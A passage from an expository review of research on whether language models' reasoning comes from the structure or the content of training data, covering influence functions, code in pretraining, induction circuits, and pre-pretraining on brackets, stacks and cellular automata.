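2. Compute how the log-probability of the answer changes with each parameter.
3. Combine the two, allowing for the fact that the rest of the training data holds some parameters firmly in place and others only loosely.

For a document x, the formula is

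influence(x) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on the document and ∇f is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. Take a model with a single parameter and some invented numbers. Raising the parameter lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. It is positive because the document pushes the parameter in the direction that makes the answer more likely.

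For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Ruis and colleagues therefore used an approximation that includes only the MLP layers and treats them as independent. To test the scores, they removed the most influential documents from a set of fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

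The two models came from the company Cohere and had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining data and scored them against 80 questions per model. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required a calculation of a kind the model could usually do: an arithmetic problem such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

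| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the same documents matter for different questions? | Mostly not | Often, if the questions are of the same type |
| Influence of documents, relative to the information in the answer | Usually higher, and more variable | Usually lower, and steadier |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | 55% of questions | 7.4% |
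| The same, larger model | 30% | 0% |
| Prominent sources | Wikipedia, trivia | Mathematics, code, scientific papers, the StackExchange question-and-answer sites |

The corpus did contain answers to some of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 sums, Ruis and colleagues found documents with the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but none of these documents ranked among the 500 most influential. The influential documents tended to show how to solve the type of problem in the question. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line.

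Both sides can use this result. The models relied on methods that work for any pair of points, and hardly at all on stored answers, which supports the structure side. But the methods came from documents about slopes. Influence scores mostly did not correlate between different types of problem, so a document that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations. That looks much more like a store of separate methods than one general ability to reason.

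If someone consistently renamed every symbol in the JavaScript function, it would still divide one difference by another, but nothing would connect it to the word "slope". A model that had learned from it would have no reason to use it when a question contained that word. Abstract data could teach the division, but a model needs text with content to learn which English questions require it.

The structure side can also object that influence scores are bound to favour specific skills. If nearly every document teaches a model to copy from earlier text, no single document's score will stand out for that skill. The method also ignored the attention layers, where, as Ruis and colleagues note, some forms of reasoning seem to happen.

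A more basic worry is that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample, which came to 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were plainly relevant, and because control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. Their evidence covers only simple mathematics, though. It also doesn't directly show how to choose training data, since, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions, the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to show it next.

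The boundaries between subjects may be less sharp than the slope questions suggest. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to a model fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and code. The examples that most helped with mathematics were mostly mathematical, but code also helped. Similarly, the examples that most helped with code were mostly code, but mathematics also helped.

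### Code in the training mix

Developers have long suspected that training on code helps models reason about other things. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. They tested this suspicion by training six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, changing only the share of code.

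Scores on reasoning in natural language were highest with 25% code, 3.4% above the model trained without code, and they held up until code made up three-quarters of the data. Scores on world knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% with 25% code and by 31% with 75%. The model trained only on code scored 86% lower on world knowledge and 18% lower on reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the tests, so it doesn't show a clean separation between reasoning and knowledge. Some reasoning tests offer only a few possible answers, so a model that guesses still scores well above zero, while guessing rarely works on trivia questions.

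Training on code before text produced better evidence for the structure side. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It did 8.8% better on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, despite training on less than half as much text. A model that began with an equal mix of code and text did 8.2% better than the text-only model on reasoning and 4.1% better on world knowledge. However, one-fifth of the first model's code data was markup, such as web pages and Markdown files, which contain plenty of ordinary prose.

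Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, made both a compute-matched and an additive comparison. In the first, code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the second, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on up to 132 billion tokens of code. The researchers trained five 374-million-parameter models on each mixture.

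Pretraining on code improved the models' arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. It also helped them translate unfamiliar kinds of sentences into logical notation. In translation, the models became better at putting the right words in the right places. Learning to close parentheses doesn't explain the improvement, because the share of outputs with balanced parentheses hardly changed.

With more code, models did worse at other tasks: turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what the reply "Ma'am, sharks never attack anybody" implies, and answering questions such as how many legs a horse has. This happened even in the additive comparison, where the models had trained on just as much English. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of English weakens what a model learns about language. Over a large collection of tasks, code significantly raised the scores at the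 upper end and made results more uneven, but it did not significantly change the average.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) attributes the benefits of code to its compositional and recursive structure. But Petty and colleagues, who left the comments in their code, speculate that seeing code beside an English description of what it does may be important. Ordinary code always supplies both the structure and the descriptions, so changing the amount of code can't show which one helps.

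In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) damaged code in controlled ways to try to separate the effects of its form and its meaning. Some edits damaged the form, such as by deleting all the spaces and line breaks. Others damaged the meaning, such as by replacing variable names with placeholders or swapping in comments from unrelated programs. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the different versions, in 3,331 experiments. Damage to form lowered scores more than damage to meaning, especially on mathematics and code.

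This favours structure, but only moderately. Deleting the indentation from a Python program changes what it does as well as how it looks. Waheed and colleagues also counted rewriting code as pseudocode as a change of form, yet pseudocode often worked as well as the original on tasks other than writing code. All the models had also had ordinary pretraining, so they had already learned a great deal of content before the experiment.

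### Load-bearing examples

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Goedecke uses a version of the content view to question the cognitive core, the proposed small model that reasons well and looks up its facts. Goedecke argues that people learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after using it many times. A model that loses its knowledge of the examples may therefore lose the technique too. Good reasoning may also need broad concepts, which may not fit into a small model. In Anthropic research cited in the essay, questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet".

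But needing examples to learn a technique is different from needing them afterwards. Most adults can do long division without remembering the exercises they did at school. Jiang and colleagues compare abstract data to the stacking games that infants play before they move on to more sophisticated reasoning and knowledge. This comparison supports their side less than it seems to, because a child whose blocks fall over is also learning about weight and balance.

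Another reply is that the examples don't have to be true. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 long worked solutions to mathematics problems, then repeated the training with solutions they had corrupted in various ways.

| Worked solutions used in fine-tuning | Average score on four mathematics tests |
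| --- | --- |
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues found that a model learned almost as much from solutions full of false arithmetic as from correct ones, but nothing from solutions with shuffled steps. They conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. By structure they mean the order of an argument, including its checks and changes of direction, but following that order depends on understanding the sentences. Their corrupted digits also fail the renaming test, which requires replacing every 7 with the same symbol. The model had already seen many correct sums in pretraining, so it could probably ignore errors like "1 + 1 = 3". The experiment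 therefore shows how little content a competent model needs to learn a new style of working, but not how much content it needed to become competent.

If reasoning relies largely on stored methods, those methods could perhaps be kept outside the network. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), a model draws on a library of about 32 million entries, each pairing a small question with a method for answering it. While working on a problem, the model describes its current difficulty and receives methods that fit. This moves much of the know-how out of the parameters, but the model still has to identify the difficulty.

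### Knowing what to look up

A model that looks up its facts must be able to tell which facts it lacks. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York." Grammatically, the statue could be the one flying. Readers rule this out without noticing, because they know about statues and air travel. A reasoner that didn't know these things could look them up in seconds, but only if it first suspected that something was wrong with the sentence.

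Expert systems made mistakes of this kind. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that the car has measles. The program can't detect that it lacks knowledge, because every rule it contains has worked correctly. Searching by topic doesn't fully solve the problem, because useful knowledge often comes from a distant subject. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar circuit may think of water pipes and look for leaks.

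The structure side answers that relevance is a skill a model can practise. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose a reasoner that sees only a short stretch of text at a time and must learn what to fetch from a separate memory and what to write back. They also tested existing models on obscure programming languages, with prompts that explained all the rules and included worked examples. In a language with only eight commands, six models from 2024 averaged about 12% accuracy. OpenAI's o1, the best of the six, could usually write a program to copy a string, but succeeded only 1% of the time at sorting a five-element list.

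Those scores are no guide to current models, but they illustrate the disagreement. Those who think competence depends on content would expect them, because the models had learned to sort in Python from Python code and the skill did not transfer. Han and colleagues instead blame the training method, and they tested an alternative on Go, using a small board. An agent that learned by trial and error from the start outplayed one that first imitated human experts. This gives some support to learning to reason without human examples, but Go has no facts to look up, so the result does not address the problem of relevance.

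A compromise would be to give the model common knowledge and leave the details in the memory. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a writer can assume readers know between several hundred thousand and a few million things about the world, such as how many tyres a car has and what happens to drivers who fall asleep. A model with that much knowledge would know, for example, that cars don't catch measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum would not have expected it to be very good at chemistry, because they thought that even a broadly informed problem-solver gets most of its power from expertise in the task.

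## What abstract data leaves behind in the network

If competence comes from structure, training on abstract data should leave mechanisms in the network that later training on text keeps using. Alternatively, the abstract phase may only leave weights that are easier to train. The controls with shuffled weights are evidence against this, but they don't show what the intact weights were doing. The clearest evidence comes from researchers who identified the mechanisms and moved them into another network.

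### The induction circuit

For each position in a text, an attention head computes a query and a key, which are two short vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and copies information from wherever the match is best. An induction circuit combines two kinds of head to continue a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is "a b c a b":

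1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of c now also carries the information "preceded by b".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final b looks for a position preceded by b. It finds c, and copies c to the output as the prediction.

An induction circuit depends on which tokens match, not on what they mean. The same weights would continue "x y z x y" with z, so the circuit still works if every document uses a new substitution of symbols. It also helps with ordinary text, such as a rare surname that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. No model can predict those pieces the first time the name appears, but the second time, the circuit can predict the rest from the first piece.

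### Five first phases compared

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether this circuit explains the benefit of a first phase. They trained 127-million-parameter networks, called donors, on up to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish web text, part-of-speech tags, or crossing brackets. They then reset everything tied to the old vocabulary and trained each donor on new English text. The table shows how much each type of first-phase data reduced perplexity compared with no first phase, using the best first-phase length for each.

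| First phase | After 10M words of English | After 30M | After 100M | After 300M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 45% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| Turkish | 37% | 13% | 0% | – |
| German | 35% | 14% | 2% | – |
| Part-of-speech tags | 20% | 13% | 2% | – |
| Crossing brackets | 11% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

Turkish is unrelated to English, but it gave most of the early benefit that English did. A very short first phase was worse than none. Donors trained on only one million words of English had 27% higher perplexity than the baseline after 10 million more words, and Fittschen and colleagues don't know why. The longer first phases therefore didn't help just because the model had already been trained on something.

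The test for induction heads used a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. It measured how much each head, when processing a token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed it in the first. The donors trained on natural language or part-of-speech tags had formed induction circuits, but the donor trained on brackets had not.

The timing is also consistent with induction heads causing the English donor's advantage. In a single long run on English, the advantage peaked at about 30% while that donor was the only network with induction heads, then shrank between about 15 and 30 million words as the baseline formed its own. The bracket donor's advantage peaked at about 15% after 4 or 5 million words, before any network had induction heads, so it must have another cause.

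Text training also kept the donor's circuit instead of building a new one. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same English donor three times, with different embeddings, tokenizers and data order. Three of its 144 heads were induction heads in every run, and those three had already been induction heads in the donor. When they did the same with one randomly initialised network, 12 different heads became induction heads, each in only one run.

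### Moving the circuit and building it by hand

All this could still be a coincidence of timing, so Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English donor into a network with random weights and trained it on 30 million words. They also did the reverse, replacing those parts of the donor with random weights.

| Parts | Share of the gain when only these parts come from the donor | Share left when the donor loses them |
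| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six randomly chosen heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six randomly chosen heads | −12% | 97% |

The first layer and the six heads contain less than 8% of the parameters. Together they accounted for about 80% of the gain, but either part was nearly useless without the other. The heads depend on the first layer for a copy of the current token and for a vector that is the same at every position.

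Copied weights could still carry hidden information about English, so Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand in a random network, without copying any of the donor's weights. They took only the positions of the heads and some statistics measured with random tokens from the donor.

The least obvious part is how to make a head attend to the previous token whatever that token is. If the query and the key both come from the vector that is the same everywhere, the words drop out and only the distance between positions matters. The network encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and the key, each pair at its own speed. The match between two positions that are Δ tokens apart is then

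ℓ(Δ) = Σ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ)

where pair p has strength Aₚ, turns by an angle θₚ per token, and has an adjustable offset φₚ. Setting φₚ equal to θₚ makes each term largest at a distance of one. For a single pair with a strength of 1 that turns by one radian per token, the match is cos 0 = 1 for the previous token, cos 1 = 0.54 for the one before that, and cos 2 = −0.42 for the next one back. Pairs that turn very slowly contribute a nearly constant negative amount, set here to −0.54. This leaves 0.46, 0 and −0.96, so the previous token stands out. (A single pair would come round again after about six more tokens. Using several pairs with different speeds avoids this.)

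After 30 million words of English, perplexity was 88.4 from a random start, 70.9 with the full donor and 70.5 with the hand-built circuit. The circuit lowered perplexity by 17.9 from the random start, about 102% of the donor's reduction of 17.5, and the difference is within the noise.

The early head start from English text therefore needed no knowledge of English. This strongly supports the idea that a network can learn something from structure alone and use it on text. It doesn't support using brackets, though, because the bracket donor never learned the circuit that completes repeats, and training on text full of content taught it very well. Articles repeat names and phrases all the time, so a network that can complete a repeat predicts them better. In bracket strings, the only rule is that each open bracket must close at some point, so an exact repeat of an earlier stretch happens only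 by chance.

The result covers one small architecture, with perplexity as the only measure, and Fittschen and colleagues tested the transplanted and hand-built circuits at only one amount of English text. The circuit matches a single preceding token, so it completes exact repeats but not loose ones. The circuit also doesn't explain why the best bracket donor was still 3% ahead of the baseline after 300 million words, when the English donor's lead had shrunk to within the noise.

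Other abstract data may teach induction better than brackets do. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained only on neural cellular automata. About 22% of the heads in these networks showed the induction pattern, compared with about 1% in random networks. The threshold was low, because a head only had to score above 99% of the heads in random networks.

The automaton networks were also tested on web text, which they had not been trained on, with the distinct tokens of each passage mapped to automaton symbols. Loss on the text fell slightly early in automaton training and later rose again. The early fall suggests that some of what the networks learned first applied to both kinds of data.

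### Stacks, queues and chains of facts

Following a chain of facts is harder than completing a repeated sequence. To find out who governs the region where an author was born, a reader first has to find the birthplace and then use it to find the governor. Shinnick and colleagues tested whether training a model on their stack task helps it answer such questions.

| Operations | Left in a stack | Left in a queue |
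| --- | --- | --- |
| push A, push B, pop, push C | A, C | B, C |
| push A, push B, push C, pop | A, B | B, C |

A push adds an item, and a pop removes the newest one from a stack or the oldest one from a queue.

Shinnick and colleagues trained a network with 135 million parameters on stacks, then on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web pages, and finally on about 20,000 questions with short answers. Each question came with the passages needed to answer it, so the network did not have to know the facts beforehand. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the network's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the network answers "Paris France", half of its words are right and no word is missing, so F1 is 2 × (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 + 1), or 67%.

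The average rose from 38.1 to 42.0 on MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four dependent steps. It rose from 41.3 to 43.5 on a second question set and from 50.4 to 51.2 on a third. A network with 360 million parameters also improved on the first two sets but not on the third. Loss on ordinary text was about the same as without the stack phase, or slightly worse, so perplexity alone would not have revealed these gains.

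The stack helped with every type of question in which one answer leads to the next, but it gave no consistent benefit on questions that combine or compare separate facts, such as which of two films came out first.

An artificial task showed the same effect more clearly. The network reads ten links in random order, such as "a leads to b", and has to predict the item one to four steps from a starting point. If a leads to b, b to c, and c to d, three steps from a end at d. Small networks trained on stacks and then on text became nearly perfect at all four distances, while those trained only on text still failed on many of the four-step cases.

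The queue produced no such gains, and the second row of the table suggests a reason. Changing the order of the operations changed what was left in the stack but not in the queue. A queue always keeps the most recently added items, so a network only has to count the pops, skip that many items from the beginning and copy the rest. With a stack, it has to work out which item each pop removed. Shinnick and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the harm the queue did to question answering. When they scrambled the order in which the network had to list the stack's contents, much of the benefit remained. The benefit apparently came more from having to track the memory than from the exact form of the answer.

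The timing of the stack training also mattered. Shinnick and colleagues inserted the same phase at the start of text training, at three points along the way, or at the end. It helped most at the start and less in the middle. At the end it didn't help at any learning rate they tried, and at the highest the MuSiQue score fell to 23.6. The early advantage persisted at every later point they tested, over billions of tokens of text.

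This doesn't fit well with the simple view that abstract data adds a skill to the model, because a skill should also help when added late. Training on stacks seems to work by changing what the network later learns from text. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to the late phase, because a network that has just trained on stacks for thousands of steps may have lost some of its English, and it had only the question training to recover it.

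### Attention layers or MLP layers

Researchers can also find out what an abstract phase leaves behind by keeping some of the layers and resetting the others. If MLP layers store a model's facts, the benefit of data without facts should be in the attention layers.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on their retrieval task with markers and values, where accuracy without an abstract phase was 11%.

| Abstract data | Keep all layers | Keep attention only | Keep MLP only |
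| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a sequence | 19% | 99% | 7% |
| Stack | 55% | 99% | 7% |
| Nested brackets | 98% | 12% | 9% |

For copying and stacks, the attention layers had learned to retrieve, and the MLP layers interfered. For nested brackets, neither kind of layer helped without the other. The English donor's induction circuit also needed both, because its attention heads relied on a constant vector from the first MLP layer. A test that separates layers by type can therefore break the mechanism it is meant to locate.

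On real data, the two main studies disagree about which layers are most useful to keep. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the gain for Java code without comments came from the attention layers, while documented code and mathematics exercises benefited most from keeping both the attention and MLP layers. For natural language, the MLP layers were more useful. Keeping only the MLP layers after training on list processing let a network match the baseline with 42% of the web text, compared with 55% when it kept every layer. Lee and colleagues found nearly the reverse after training on automata. Resetting the attention layers hurt results the most on both web text and code, and keeping the MLP layers made results on web text worse.

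The studies used different abstract data and models of very different sizes, and either difference might explain their conflicting results. Until someone varies these one at a time, the popular view that attention handles reasoning and MLP layers store facts is only a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues find their result puzzling because data that states no facts improved the MLP layers, which are supposed to store facts.

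Some parts of networks trained on different abstract tasks can be combined. In one experiment, attention layers from a network trained to remove duplicates were joined with MLP layers from one trained on a cellular automaton. After further training on four small tasks, the combined network averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 81% for the best single source and 57% for a random start.

### How much is just easier training

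When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, accuracy on the retrieval task fell from 99% to 17%, close to the 11% reached from a random start. On sorting, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. A random start reached 83%, so the shuffled weights kept about 70% of the gain. The sorting results varied a lot from run to run, but the abstract phase may have helped there mostly by giving the weights suitable sizes.

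After an abstract phase, a few attention heads concentrate on very few positions, and those heads account for most of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues also used the retrieval task to test whether sharp focus alone explains the benefit. When they forced three heads in a fresh network to be equally focused, that network did much worse than the one with the abstract phase, so it matters where the heads attend.

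Lee and colleagues ran their controls with natural text as the second phase, which makes them more relevant to language. Training on automata first lowered the perplexity of a 400-million-parameter model on web text from 17.83 to 16.32. Starting from random weights with the same basic statistics as the automaton-trained network's gave 17.77, about 4% of that gain. Starting from weights set by a published formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained models gave 17.81.

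But Stern and colleagues then reproduced an automaton experiment with the same model size and corpus, and found that the gain depended on a setting in the baseline. The original experiment drew the embeddings at random with a standard deviation of 1, and automata cut perplexity by 5.4%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the networks with and without automata training became indistinguishable. Lee and colleagues' controls seem to have changed only the other layers, in which case they could not have revealed this effect.

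This is the best evidence for the view that abstract data just makes training easier. The automata may have done no more than compensate for badly scaled embeddings. But there is a second reading, which the induction experiments make plausible: a network with a better start may learn the same machinery from text so quickly that having it in advance is no longer worth anything. Final perplexity can't distinguish between the two. (Stern and colleagues also didn't look for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, though they did so in other experiments.)

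For their second argument, Stern and colleagues gave the abstract data and the text a shared vocabulary, so that they could keep measuring how well a network predicted automata or brackets after it moved on to English. Its predictions began to get worse as soon as the text started. We would expect a network to get worse at predicting brackets once it stops seeing them, so this alone proves little. But predictions of code also got worse, even though English text contains many of the same words. Stern and colleagues conclude that text training gradually overwrites what the first phase taught. Mixing the abstract data into every batch prevented the forgetting, but didn't significantly improve results on English.

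A model can get worse at a task and still keep some of the mechanism behind it. The English donor's induction heads stayed where they were through training on 100 million words of new text with a new vocabulary. Nobody has yet tracked individual heads in models trained first on automata or stacks and then on text, so it is unknown how much of the mechanism survives in those models.

### Skills that have carried over

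The two explanations also overlap, since a network that already has an induction circuit is easier to train on English because of what the circuit computes. The evidence for reusable computation is strongest for completing an exact repeat, where a circuit without any content reproduced the whole effect on language. For following a chain of facts given in the prompt, the evidence is good but indirect, because it comes from the contrast between stack and queue and nobody has identified the circuit. Retrieving a value by its marker clearly depends on the arrangement of the weights, but Jiang and colleagues showed this in networks that never read any text. Their result does fit the finding of Yamaguchi and colleagues that in larger models the gains accompany better long-range retrieval and not better grammar.

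These elementary skills amount to finding an earlier item, copying it, and using it to find the next one, over at most four steps. Abstract data has also raised scores on broader tests, such as school mathematics, but nobody has traced those gains to a particular computation, and they could come from the same few operations. No experiment has shown a network learning from abstract data alone how to weigh conflicting evidence or plan a piece of work. Even the elementary skills didn't help answer questions until the network could read. Shinnick and colleagues' network needed 2.7 billion tokens of English before its practice with stacks raised its MuSiQue score by four points.

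## Whether the gains last and are worth their cost

Developers train even small language models on trillions of tokens, while Hu and colleagues' largest bracket experiment stopped at 1.6 billion. If a network without an abstract phase catches up soon after that point, abstract data has little practical use, and text must teach the same skills anyway. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined this, and their results seem at first to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a short phase of brackets still raised benchmark scores after 100 billion tokens of text. Stern and colleagues found that training on text alone always gave at least as low a loss for the same amount of computation.

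### A replication in six languages

In small experiments, repeating a training run can reverse the result. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiments in English and five other European languages, with three model sizes and two tokenizers. Each model trained on brackets for 500 steps and then on about 655 million tokens of text. They ran every combination three times with different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the initial parameters.

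Hu and colleagues reported a 33% saving in training tokens, from a single run. In the replication, results ranged from savings of more than 28% to a deficit of 33%, meaning that the model trained without brackets reached the same loss with about a third fewer tokens. The largest model with one of the tokenizers, trained on nested brackets before English, saved 16% with one seed but had deficits of 17% and 22% with the other two. Part of this variation comes from how the saving is calculated, because loss falls very slowly late in training and a tiny difference in loss becomes a large difference in tokens.

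In the smallest models, brackets helped with all three seeds in 20 of the 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type, hurt with all three in six, and gave mixed results in the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, so the original finding holds up for small English models.

The tokenizer made a surprising difference. Brackets helped steadily in 15 of 24 combinations with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3, but in only five with the one from Google's Gemma 3. The brackets are written as numbers, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits. Bracket 209 therefore becomes three tokens, and the network has to match strings of digits instead of single symbols.

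Riazhskykh and colleagues also expected crossing brackets to help most with languages where grammatical links between words often cross. They found no such pattern, which is evidence against the idea that brackets prepare a network for grammar.

### Larger models and more text

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. They processed 32 times as many tokens in each training step as the replication did, which averages out much of the noise. They compared four text mixtures. One was only web text, and the other three, from the open model projects SmolLM3, OLMo3 and Marin, also included code and mathematics. The abstract phase used about one billion tokens of crossing brackets, and the usual text phase used 21 billion tokens.

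They scored each model on ten benchmarks of reading comprehension, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. Brackets raised the average score by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at one billion and 1.3 at three billion. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on the Marin mixture, gained 0.6 points when averaged over its training run. The OLMo3 mixture was an exception. It showed no gain at one or three billion parameters, and nobody has explained why.

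The gains did not fade with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model with brackets led its baseline by 1.6 points on web text and by 1.2 on Marin. The 7-billion-parameter model led by 1.0 when its run ended at 75.5 billion tokens. On Marin, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens of text, while its baseline reached 62.0% only after 84 billion, so one billion tokens of brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of text.

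Most of these comparisons come from single runs, but Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the 21-billion-token experiment on Marin with three seeds at three billion parameters and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These gains varied far less than any results in the replication, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

### Retrieval instead of grammar

Hu and colleagues argued that brackets help because they resemble grammar. If that is right, the models should also have become better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The table shows the change for 3-billion-parameter models, averaged over the four text mixtures.

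| First phase | Ten benchmarks (points) | Grammar (points) | Loss on the repeated-list test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More ordinary text | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.02 |
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.06 |
| Brackets with markers that show which ones match | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.04 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.08 |
| Lists with duplicates removed | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.59 |

Across three model sizes and four mixtures, training on crossing brackets improved grammar in nine of twelve cases, but the gain was larger than its fluctuations between checkpoints in only one. After 100 billion tokens of web text, the model trained with brackets preferred the grammatical sentence 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the baseline. The model trained with brackets still did better than the baseline on the ten benchmarks.

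Retrieval improved more reliably. In the repeated-list test, a model reads a list of nouns and later reads it again. Training on crossing brackets lowered the loss in all twelve cases, and in seven of them by more than the fluctuations. The two benchmarks that improved in every case, and a third that improved in ten, all require answers that depend on the preceding passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that matching a closing bracket to a distant opening one trains a model to retrieve material from far back in the text.

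I would expect that to be part of the answer, but the evidence is thinner than the count of twelve suggests.

The test averages the loss over the whole text, including the first list, so it partly measures ordinary prediction. With one of the three seeds on Marin, the loss on this test got slightly worse while the benchmark average still rose by 1.9 points.

### The task that did harm

Jiang and colleagues found that removing duplicates from lists was one of the most useful training tasks and helped with both language and code. But in the larger models, it lowered scores by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a network can do this task by keeping a record of the numbers it has seen, so the task never trains it to find a particular earlier position. This is doubtful, because after writing a 7, the network has to find the 7 in the original list and move on to the next number it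 has not yet written.

Differences in the set-up are other possible explanations. About two million tokens of lists were enough for Jiang and colleagues, while the larger models trained on about 500 times as many. Jiang and colleagues also used sequences of at most 128 tokens, while those in the later study had about 2,000 numbers.

They also counted the loss only on the answer, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues define the loss over every token. The answer is never longer than the original list, so at least half of the tokens in Yamaguchi and colleagues' loss were random numbers that no network could predict. Ri and Tsuruoka had found that training on independent random tokens can leave a network worse off than no training. The damaged models' scores also swung by several points from one checkpoint to the next, which looks more like unstable training than a missing skill. Until someone varies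 these details one at a time, the result is weak evidence about which structures are useful.

### Better starting points for the baseline

Abstract data may help only by compensating for a poorly initialised baseline. For example, the gain from pretraining on cellular automata disappeared when Stern and colleagues drew the initial embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1.

A plausible reason is that layers already trained on automata have learned to produce larger outputs. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that starts as the token's embedding. If the embeddings are very large, a new layer's outputs hardly change this vector early in training. Larger outputs would therefore give the trained layers an advantage unrelated to automata.

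No single way of setting the initial weights is best for every network. In the reproduction, the standard deviation of 0.02 worked best. In the researchers' own models, the best choice with plenty of text was a "spectral" scheme, which sets the scale of each layer from its dimensions. A fair comparison therefore requires trying several schemes, both with and without the abstract phase.

Stern and colleagues ran an additive comparison with a 336-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate and other settings separately for each case. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as people may learn from, both brackets and automata beat the best baseline. With one billion tokens, the advantage disappeared under the spectral scheme but persisted under the other two. Abstract data therefore seems to teach the model something that a small amount of text does not, and also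 to compensate for a poor start.

The results of Fittschen and colleagues fit this pattern. Their network with the longest bracket phase was still 3% ahead of the baseline after 300 million words of English (roughly 420 million tokens), but networks with four shorter bracket phases finished within 1% of the baseline.

### Abstract data on a fixed budget

For their compute-matched comparisons, Stern and colleagues added their own corpus, designed to train retrieval. Each document assigns arbitrary values to names, such as "r is Q S T", and later refers back to a name, so the network has to recall its value. The table shows the loss on web text, in bits per byte, for three compute budgets measured in arithmetic operations.

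| First phase and its share of the budget | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Text from another web corpus, 5% | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Crossing brackets, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Crossing brackets, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Cellular automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Cellular automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
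| Names and values, 5% | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |

The differences are small. Tripling the budget from 10¹⁸ operations lowers the baseline's loss by 5.7%. By a rough calculation from that trend, cutting the budget by 5% would raise the loss by a little under 0.3%, to about 0.982. The networks that spent this 5% on abstract data ended at about 0.983, so training on it gave no better loss than leaving that compute unused would have.

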